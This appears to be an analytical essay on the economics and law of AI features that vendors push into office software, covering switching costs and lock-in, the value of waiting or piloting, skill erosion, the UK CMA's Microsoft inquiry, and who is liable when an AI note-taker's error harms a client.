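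It often makes sense for a busy person not to check an AI summary. Suppose an automatic summary of a long email thread is wrong 2 percent of the time, a mistake wastes an hour of the reader's time on average, and checking means spending three minutes reading the thread. Mistakes then waste an average of 1.2 minutes per summary, so the reader is better off trusting it. But if the same mistake means the firm must do 50 hours of work for an angry client, the expected loss is an hour per summary, and the firm would want someone to check every one. A firm that bought the summariser might have worked this out and told staff which threads to read in full. If the summaries appeared without the firm choosing them, each reader will probably consider only their own time.

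## Why an adopted AI system can be costly to remove

Suppose an accounting firm wants to get rid of its automatic email summaries because they keep leaving out clients' deadlines. If the summaries arrived in an update and nobody relies on them, an administrator may be able to turn them off in a minute. Removing an AI assistant is much harder if the firm has used it to draft letters for three years, has connected it to client records and no longer employs the people who used to write the drafts.

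Removing an AI system can involve six kinds of work.

| Layer | What the firm has to do | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | Turn the feature off for everyone | The vendor may not provide a setting for this |
| The contract | Stop paying | The contract may run for years, or the price may cover a whole suite |
| Data and custom workflows | Export records and rebuild templates and links to other programs | Another product may not be able to read them |
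| Staff skills | Do the work unaided again, or learn another tool | People may have forgotten how, or never learned |
| Staffing and organisation | Hire or reassign people to do what the AI did | Those who used to do it may have left |
| Alternatives | Find another supplier | Rivals may have closed, or may not work with the firm's other software |

An AI system that is easy to switch off can still be hard to remove, because people may have become used to working with it. Similarly, anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings for free, but most people would type badly on the new layout for weeks.

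When a feature arrives in an update, removing it at first usually involves only switching it off and dealing with the contract. People seldom put effort into writing templates or connecting client records for a tool they didn't want. But staff can come to depend on a feature without anyone deciding that they should. If trainees use a new feature to write every client letter for three years, the firm may end up with nobody under 25 who can write one without it.

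### Switching costs

A *switching cost* is the money, time, retraining or lost data that leaving a product requires of a customer. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep customers with a product they would not choose if they were starting over.

Vendors have good reason to charge new customers a low price if leaving will be expensive later. Paul Klemperer modelled this in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). Suppose two vendors sell equally good assistants that cost 50 per user per year to supply, and switching costs the customer 30 per user. In the second year, the existing vendor can charge just under 80, because the rival can't profitably charge less than 50 and switching would add 30. In the first year, both vendors expect to earn that extra 30 later if they win the customer, so competition drives the price down to 20. The customer pays about 100 per user over the two years,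 the same as if switching were free.

So switching costs need not leave customers worse off, as long as vendors compete for them before they are locked in. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer concluded in their review of this research, *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), that such early competition can work well, but that switching costs more often weaken competition and help established firms.

When a vendor adds an AI assistant to an office suite, no rival has bid for the customer's AI business, so the customer may later face a higher price without having had an early bargain. The near-free AI that US federal agencies could get in 2025 is closer to the early bargain in Klemperer's first year. Whether agencies later pay a higher price depends on how hard the AI has become to replace by the time the offers end.

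### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

A product can also become hard to leave because many other people use it. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies that both become more valuable as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all firms value assistant A at 10 more than assistant B, and the other half value B at 10 more than A. Each firm that adopts an assistant makes it worth 1 more to later adopters, because they benefit from add-ons, tutorials and workers who already know it.

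If firms choose one at a time in random order, each picks its favourite at first. Once product A happens to be more than 10 users ahead, even firms that prefer product B choose A, and from then on A's lead can only grow. One of the two always wins, and which one depends on chance. The winner's lead is harder to reverse than an information cascade, which a little bad news can break, because the leading product really has become more useful.

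That lead depends more on use than on access. When a vendor switches on an assistant for a million customers, those who never open it don't write tutorials for it or learn skills that another employer would want.

The best-known example of this kind of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the layout, designed for early typewriters whose type bars tended to jam, survived because typists learned it and employers bought machines to suit them. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

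Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and noted that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on his layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, large employers would have had a strong incentive to retrain their typists.

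Their criticism undermines the inference that a product is inferior because people have kept it for a long time. A firm that keeps an AI assistant for ten years may be locked in or may simply like it. But the criticism doesn't refute Arthur's model, and learning to type again is still a nuisance. The difficulty of switching also depends on who else has to switch. An accounting firm can change its drafting assistant without its clients changing theirs, but a new file format is useless to the firm if clients can't open it.

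### The value of waiting

If an AI system will be costly to remove, it may be worth learning more before adopting it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who waits can still build on a wild valley next year, but can't restore the valley after building on it. It can therefore be right to wait even when building looks slightly better on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

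Suppose an AI system will either gain a firm 10 a year or lose it 8 a year for ten years. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the firm will know which it faces after the first year. If it adopts now, it can expect to gain 1 in the first year, the average of 10 and −8. If the system turns out well, the firm gains another 90 over the remaining nine years. If not, the firm pays to remove it, if that costs less than the 72 it would lose by keeping it. Adopting now is therefore worth 1 + 45 = 46, minus half the removal cost.

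If the firm waits a year, it gains nothing in the first year and adopts only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 90, or 45.

| Removal cost | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 36 | 45 |
| 72 or more | 10 | 45 |

Waiting is better if removal costs more than 2, which is only a fifth of the gain the system would produce in one good year.

The bottom row also applies to a firm that never checks whether the system is helping. Such a firm keeps the system for ten years whether or not the system helps, so adoption is worth 10 even if removal is free, the same as for a firm that cannot remove it. Failing to check is a particular danger with supply-pushed AI, because nobody may have that job.

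### Learning by trying

The example assumes that a firm learns the answer by waiting, perhaps from other firms' experience. This assumption is reasonable if the question is whether a product leaks data, but less so if the firm wants to know whether an assistant can handle its own clients' letters.

If the firm can learn only by using the system, it gains nothing by waiting. With a removal cost of 20, adopting in a year is worth 31, while adopting now is worth 36. A small trial may be better than either. If the trial costs 5, reveals the answer after a year and costs nothing to end, it is worth 45 − 5 = 40.

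Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models this choice among deploying AI fully, piloting it and waiting. In his model, a firm's gain depends on its skill with AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available. A firm that waits sees how much AI has improved but doesn't get better at using it. A pilot builds that skill because staff learn which tasks suit the AI, prepare data and practise checking its answers. A firm that deploys fully gains at once, but its installed system may get only part of the benefit of later improvements.

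For example, let the firm's skill be 10 and AI quality be 1 this year, rising to 3 or staying at 1 next year with equal probability. Full deployment costs 12, and the installed system captures a fifth of any improvement. A pilot costs 2 and raises the firm's skill to 14. Over the two years, the options are worth:

- Deploying now: 10 this year and an average of 12 next year, minus 12, or 10.
- Waiting: a half chance of gaining 30 − 12, or 9.
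- Piloting: the average of 14 − 12 and 42 − 12, minus 2, or 14.

If AI improves faster, so that next year's quality is 2 or 4, the value of deploying now rises only to 12, while the value of waiting rises to 18 and that of piloting to 28. Faster progress can therefore strengthen the case for committing later, even though it makes AI more valuable.

The result depends heavily on what share of later improvements the installed system receives. In the slower case, deploying now beats the pilot if that share is above 60 percent. An assistant that the vendor hosts and keeps upgrading might well exceed this. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, also treats the cost of installing AI as the irreversible part and leaves out the cost of removing it. The vendor has already done most of the work of installing a pushed feature, so the customer's main reason for caution is the cost of removing it.

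An assistant that is switched on by default could serve as a free pilot, but only if someone compares its results with the old way of working while the firm can still go back.

### Harms that reach other people

A firm deciding when to adopt AI normally counts its own losses, but some of the harm may fall on others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous. Industries that have already adopted it may be unable to stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage, and that society should usually adopt gradually, speeding up as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because there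 is more to lose.

A software update that reaches a whole industry in a week is the opposite of gradual adoption. But the case for going slowly is strongest if society learns about the dangers simply as time passes. If people discover the dangers mainly by using the technology, a limited early release is more useful, as the pilot was for the firm. The model is also about technologies that could do serious damage across an industry, which most email summaries could not do.

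David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand its effects, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct later, and thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. For an office, that might mean keeping client records in a format that other programs can read, or having trainees write some letters unaided even though an AI assistant is faster.

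### The UK investigation of Microsoft

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating how hard it is for organisations to leave Microsoft's business software. On 16 October 2026, it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal category for companies with substantial and entrenched market power. The proposal covers PC operating systems, office suites, security software, server operating systems and databases. About 20 million people in the UK use the software each month, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (2026).

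Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA found Microsoft had a strong position in all five areas and attributed this to "the barriers customers face when switching". Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the barriers include Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of using products that work together.

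These findings are about the software that Copilot comes with. The CMA still plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals can compete on equal terms. The distinction matters because an assistant can be easy to turn off even if the software suite it comes with is hard to leave. A customer who turns off one AI feature will probably still be with the same supplier when it releases another.

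Microsoft opposes the designation, arguing that the proposed scope is too broad and that commercial success isn't evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). In an earlier submission, Microsoft (2026) described Copilot as an optional paid add-on that administrators control. That is true of the full version, but most business customers also get the free Copilot Chat without asking for it. Microsoft also pointed out that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and that many organisations combine Microsoft's products with other companies'. This is good evidence that people can add a second assistant but weaker evidence that they can leave Microsoft, since someone who uses ChatGPT all day can still keep all their files in Word.

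An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that organisations face barriers to switching away from Microsoft at almost every layer. Staff may have used Microsoft's programs for their whole careers, contracts with large customers typically last at least three years, and companies' files and security systems are built around Microsoft's software. The provider also argued that an assistant is only as useful as the emails, documents and meetings it can read, and that rivals need the customer to have a Copilot licence to get some of the best access to them. If so, a rival assistant with a better model might still be less useful to a firm that dropped Copilot.

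The provider competes with Microsoft and wants the CMA to restrict Microsoft. Microsoft says it supports open standards that let any AI agent connect to data. The CMA has also commissioned research on customers' alternatives and their ability to switch (*Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). This research should be less partial than either company's claims.

The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make its final decision. Designation would allow the CMA to introduce requirements for Microsoft, but it would not impose any by itself or mean that Microsoft had broken the law.

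### Losing skills

Even with good alternatives on the market, a firm may find that its staff can no longer work without AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes a similar problem at an accounting firm that had relied on software to automate part of its work. How much its accountants had forgotten became clear only when the firm stopped using the software.

The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their four Polish clinics introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in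 22.4 percent in the three months afterwards.

This may mean that the doctors had become less skilled or less attentive without AI. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI after it arrived, so the two groups may have differed. The clinics also did many more examinations after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. Since AI normally helps doctors find more, something besides lost skill had probably changed. Three months of data also can't show whether skills recover.

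*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a randomised experiment, so its comparison is fairer, though its participants were still learning the subject. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A firm that gives trainees an assistant on their first day should therefore be more concerned that they will never learn the necessary skills than that its senior staff will lose them.

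Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of office work, an accountant might still write a decent letter but be slower to notice that a client's figures make no sense.

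None of these studies compared AI that people chose with AI that others pushed on them. People probably lose skills in proportion to how much they rely on AI, so a chatbot someone uses all day would be a greater risk than a button they rarely press. Automatic summaries could be an exception among pushed features, because people may stop reading long emails without ever deciding to use AI.

### Software that AI writes

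Code written by an AI keeps running after a firm cancels its subscription, but changing that code can be difficult. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) argues that as AI systems do more software development, control over the means of producing software becomes more important and new dependencies arise. Human developers usually keep the specifications and tests they approve, but AI agents overwrite some of the plans, notes and discarded versions they produce while working. A team that stops using agents may therefore have the code without knowing why it was designed that way.

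Evidence on individual programmers supports only part of this conceptual argument. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with AI. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which supported the research and sells AI coding tools. The programmers worked on the tasks only briefly, and the quiz can't show how well a team would maintain a large program years later.

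A programmer who doesn't understand old code can ask another company's AI to explain it. AI may therefore make it easier to switch AI suppliers while making it much harder to stop using AI altogether.

### Chinese models that American firms chose

AI can be hard to remove even when firms sought it out, which suggests that lock-in does not come mainly from supplier push. American companies' use of Chinese AI models is a strong example. These models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run it on their own servers. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on 20 November 2026 that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

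Airbnb and DoorDash's adoption of Chinese AI models was demand-pulled. Neither company had a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer or had paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six developers. Yet the House committees warned that removing Chinese models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

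That warning draws on an analogy with Chinese telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China wrote that replacing AI models and products derived from them "can take months of work". Both want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, so they have reason to emphasise the dangers of Chinese ones. The longer estimate is plausible if models spread through many companies' products, but it has not been tested against any company's experience.

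DoorDash told lawmakers it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash may have had reason to shade these answers because the lawmakers disapproved of the models, but they are among the few published figures on how long an AI system takes to remove.

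The chairmen say the low prices are partly deliberate. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who said China's approach combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. They also report that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. This resembles Klemperer's cheap first year, except that a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

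A supplier's choice of model can also be pushed onto its customers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. Until then, customers who had chosen Cursor could hardly plan to replace a base model they didn't know they were using.

### How adoption began and how deeply a system is built in

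DoorDash chose all its Chinese AI models itself, so how adoption began can't explain why one would take six months to replace and most of the others almost no time. The difference seems to come from how deeply each model was built into other systems. Similarly, a firm that never customised Copilot Chat can turn it off with one setting, regardless of how the firm got it.

How deeply an AI system is built into people's work depends partly on whether they chose it. People connect tools they like to their records and reorganise their work around them, so chosen AI probably becomes harder to remove on average than pushed AI. Comparing only systems that are equally deeply built in would hide this effect. It would show only whether a pushed system is harder to remove than a chosen one that does the same job.

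An AI system may be harder to remove when it arrives in a vendor's update than when a firm chooses to buy it. A firm that buys an assistant can negotiate for an export format or a short contract before it signs, but a firm that receives one in an update has already signed. Removing the assistant may not save money either. Google Workspace customers who switch off Gemini still pay the higher price. DoorDash could make its six-month estimate because its engineers knew where they had put the model. A firm whose staff gradually built their work around an unapproved assistant would first have to find out who was using it and for what.

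## Who answers for an AI feature nobody chose

A catering firm in the EU plans its events over video calls. Its software vendor releases an update that switches on an AI note-taker for all customers, and the firm's administrator leaves the setting alone. On a call soon afterwards, a client says that her guests can eat nuts but she can't. The AI records only that nuts are fine. The cook, who wasn't on the call, plans the menu from the notes. The client ends up in hospital, which costs her €30,000 in bills and lost earnings.

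Everyone involved has an excuse. The vendor warned users that AI makes mistakes and didn't know anyone would rely on the notes for allergy information. The firm's managers never asked for a note-taker, the administrator didn't change anything, and the cook trusted software that the firm had approved.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible. Thompson, who was writing about government, preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether that person had a good excuse, rather than blame whoever is in charge or blame everyone collectively. Ignorance is a good excuse only for someone who couldn't have been expected to know better. The administrator's excuse therefore depends on whether the vendor announced the change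 and whether checking such announcements was part of the job. The vendor has a weaker excuse because it could easily have foreseen that people would act on meeting notes.

In practice, blame may fall on the staff who use the feature. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for an accident, even one who had little control over the automated system. Her examples included the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. A policy that makes staff responsible for everything an AI assistant writes, without giving them time to check it, has the same effect.

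### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took an economic approach, arguing that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

Suppose the vendor has 100,000 business customers. Of these, 99,000 are ordinary offices, where mistakes in the notes cause an average of €10 of harm per office a year. The other 1,000 are caterers, where the average is €2,000. The vendor could halve the harm everywhere by spending €500,000 a year on making the note-taker flag statements it may have got wrong. Each caterer could prevent 90 percent of the harm from its own notes by reading allergies back to customers, at a cost of €100 a year in staff time.

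| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €2,990,000 | €2,990,000 |
| Vendor | €500,000 | €1,495,000 | €1,995,000 |
| Caterers | €100,000 | €1,190,000 | €1,290,000 |
| Both | €600,000 | €595,000 | €1,195,000 |

Ideally, the vendor and the caterers both act. No caterer would spend €500,000 to improve the vendor's software, and the vendor can't read menus back to customers it has never met. If the law made only one of them pay, the other would have less reason to do its part, whether that means caterers checking allergies or the vendor improving the notes.

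When a vendor switches a feature on by default, that adds a reason to hold the vendor liable. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, a party that took reasonable care owes nothing for any harm that remains. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, so it also has a reason to do less of the activity.

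Suppose the vendor has already improved the notes, but they still cause €5 of harm a year at an ordinary office that would value them at only €3. It would be better if that office didn't have the note-taker. The vendor has a reason to leave it off there if it must pay for all the harm, but not if it pays only for harm caused by its carelessness. When the vendor switched the feature on for 100,000 customers, it alone decided how widely the note-taker would run.

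The argument weakens when the employer knows something important that the vendor doesn't. A note-taker that is accurate enough for sales meetings may not be accurate enough for allergies, and only the caterer knows that its kitchen uses the notes. The argument weakens further if the vendor clearly explained the feature and the caterer decided to keep it, because the caterer then chose to adopt it.

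### The customer's claim against the caterer

The customer would probably sue the caterer first, because she has a contract with it and may not know who made the note-taker. Courts have so far shown little sympathy for businesses that blame their AI.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the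 chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a contract could protect a company in this position. Air Canada said its terms excluded liability but didn't produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never had to decide.

A German case from 12 May 2026 goes further. A chatbot on a beauty clinic's website told a user that the clinic's two managing directors, known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but not specialists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claims.

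The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, that it had drawn only on accurate material from the clinic, and that people know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected these arguments. It treated the chatbot as a tool the clinic used to talk to customers, and held the clinic responsible for any fault of the contractor's. The clinic had also shown that it could control the chatbot, because after the complaint it easily added an instruction and a filter that stopped the false answers. On the last argument, the court doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot it thought customers wouldn't believe. The ruling is not final, since the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

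The defendants in both cases, Air Canada and the clinic, chose to put chatbots on their websites. The Hamm court attributed the answers to the clinic because an operator has enough influence over the system and sets it in motion. The caterer could point out that the vendor set the note-taker in motion. This probably wouldn't help much, because the customer's complaint is that the caterer served her nuts. A caterer has to be careful about allergies, and relying on unchecked notes is careless no matter who switched on the software.

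American courts had not decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). But a California law, AB 316, already prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, so a caterer there could argue that the vendor shares the blame.

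### The customer's claim against the vendor

The court ruling closest to the case of a pushed feature concerns the AI Overviews in Google's search results. A publisher complained that an overview had associated it with scams. The overview had linked the publisher to other companies, although none of the web pages it cited did so. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims.

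Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could follow the links to check it. The court answered that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also noted that people don't need AI summaries to use a search engine, so the special protection that German law gives to search results didn't apply.

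This reasoning applies well to pushed AI because it depends on who introduced and controls a feature. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling as the kind of accountability AI needs. But Google shows its overviews directly to the public, while the note-taker gives its notes to a caterer, which decides what to do with them. The ruling also concerns an injunction, not compensation, and Google has said it will appeal, ASIS International reports. In a similar case, an American company is seeking over $100 million from Google after customers cancelled contracts because of a statement that the company says Google's AI invented. That case went back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

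In the EU, the customer may soon have a more direct claim. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that faulty updates and missing security updates can make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it first sold the product. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the manufacturer's own update introduced the defect.

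The directive has several other features that would help the customer:

- The vendor can't use its contract to limit what it owes her.
- It can't reduce her compensation because the caterer was careless too, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the caterer.
- A court can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.

She could still lose, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and the vendor could argue that its notes are just information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The customer would reply that the columnist was giving advice, while the note-taker was supposed to record what she said and failed. No court has yet decided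 whether a faulty AI summary is more like bad advice or a failed recording.

If the vendor released the note-taker before 9 December, the old rules probably apply. If the vendor adds it later to a program it has sold for years, the customer would have to show that the update counts as a new product. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as reaching the market on the date of the change, which would support her case if the update is that substantial. Countries also have to write the directive into their own law, and Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

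The largest gap is financial loss. Suppose the AI had recorded the wrong date instead, and the caterer never turned up to the party. The customer might lose €10,000, but the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to private property or data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will likewise be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses while acting on someone's behalf. Most mistakes in office work cost people money rather than injure them, so the directive will seldom apply to the AI features that suppliers push most widely.

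In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless provider or user of AI caused harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and supports a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to make one.

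### The administrator and the cook

The customer has little reason to sue the administrator or the cook, who probably can't pay €30,000. Employers are generally liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work. An employer that pays may try to recover the money from the employee, but many countries restrict this. German labour courts, for example, generally let employees off for slight carelessness, make them share the loss for ordinary carelessness, and hold them fully liable only for more serious fault.

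The administrator and the cook are more likely to face discipline. The administrator may deserve it if the vendor sent a clear notice and the firm had asked someone to read such notices. If the firm never gave anyone that task, the managers were at fault. The cook couldn't have known the notes were wrong, but could have asked whether anyone had checked them. How serious that omission was depends on whether the kitchen normally confirmed allergies and whether the notes looked like something a colleague had written.

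Members of regulated professions have less protection. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court raised doubts. The lawyers had chosen to use ChatGPT, but a lawyer who copied a false citation from an assistant added by a software update would have the same duty to check it.

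### What the caterer can recover from the vendor

If the caterer pays the customer, it may want the vendor to contribute, but its contract will probably make this difficult. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, as OpenAI's standard business terms do. If the caterer pays €14 a month for each of ten users, it can recover at most €1,680 of its €30,000 under such a cap. If the contract counts only the fees for the service that failed, the caterer could recover nothing, because the note-taker was free.

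Vendors also disclaim responsibility for accuracy. OpenAI's business terms make customers responsible for evaluating the output, and Microsoft's 2025 terms described the consumer version of Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses caused by its AI agent.

Some vendors offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs and damages. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promise to defend business customers against claims that AI output infringes copyright, subject to conditions. These copyright promises don't protect a firm whose AI gives wrong information about an allergy.

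These terms also apply to AI that customers choose, but the caterer accepted its terms years ago for video calls, when the worst likely failure was a dropped connection. Courts in some countries can strike down unfair limits even in contracts between businesses, but suing could cost more than the caterer hopes to recover.

### Whether leaving a feature on counts as using it

The EU's AI Act gives duties to two main parties. The *provider* develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is an organisation "using an AI system under its authority", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The vendor is clearly a provider, and would be even if the note-taker were free. It is less clear whether the caterer is a deployer.

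Validaitor's *Third-Party Embedded AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that a company generally becomes a deployer when its staff use an embedded feature for work, even if it never selected the feature. Validaitor has a commercial interest in companies worrying about compliance, but its reading fits the law's wording. AI Act Register Pilot's *Deployer obligations* (2026), an unofficial guide, interprets "under its authority" as deciding the purpose and terms of use. The caterer's managers never decided either, but the same guide says that professional use by a single employee is enough to make a company a deployer.

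Once the cook plans a menu from the notes, the caterer would struggle to argue that it isn't using the note-taker. That argument is stronger if the software writes notes that nobody reads, but less so if the caterer's administrator saw a notice and decided to leave the feature on. If nobody has held a meeting since the update, the caterer has access to the feature but isn't using it.

A deployer currently has few duties in a case like this. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this requirement in July, partly because of the burden on small firms. Organisations must now "take measures to support" AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short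 guide telling staff to check AI notes might well be enough for the caterer, but the caterer can't write that guide until it knows it has a note-taker.

The Act's strongest duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select or evaluate staff. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee these systems, keep logs for at least six months and tell workers before using the systems, according to Kovrr, a company that sells risk management software. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Most duties to tell people about AI have applied since 2 August 2026, but meeting them wouldn't have corrected the caterer's notes.

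Ordinary meeting notes aren't high-risk, but if the caterer started using the note-taker to score its employees' performance, the caterer could become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to supply documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and a customer that never chose the feature is unlikely to have read them.

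The AI Act would not itself entitle the customer to compensation. As LG München I noted, it lets people complain to a regulator and leaves their other legal remedies unchanged.

### Who is responsible for the data

The customer's allergy is health information, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than most personal data. The GDPR assigns most duties to the *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. The caterer is normally the controller of its customer records, and the software vendor is its processor.

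The vendor switched on the note-taker and began recording and summarising conversations without the caterer's instruction. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The vendor would probably answer that the caterer had agreed to new features in its contract. This argument is much weaker if the vendor also uses the recordings to train its own AI than if the notes serve only the caterer.

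They could also be joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. The caterer's share of responsibility may be smaller, because it only failed to remove a note-taker, whereas the shop had added the button itself.

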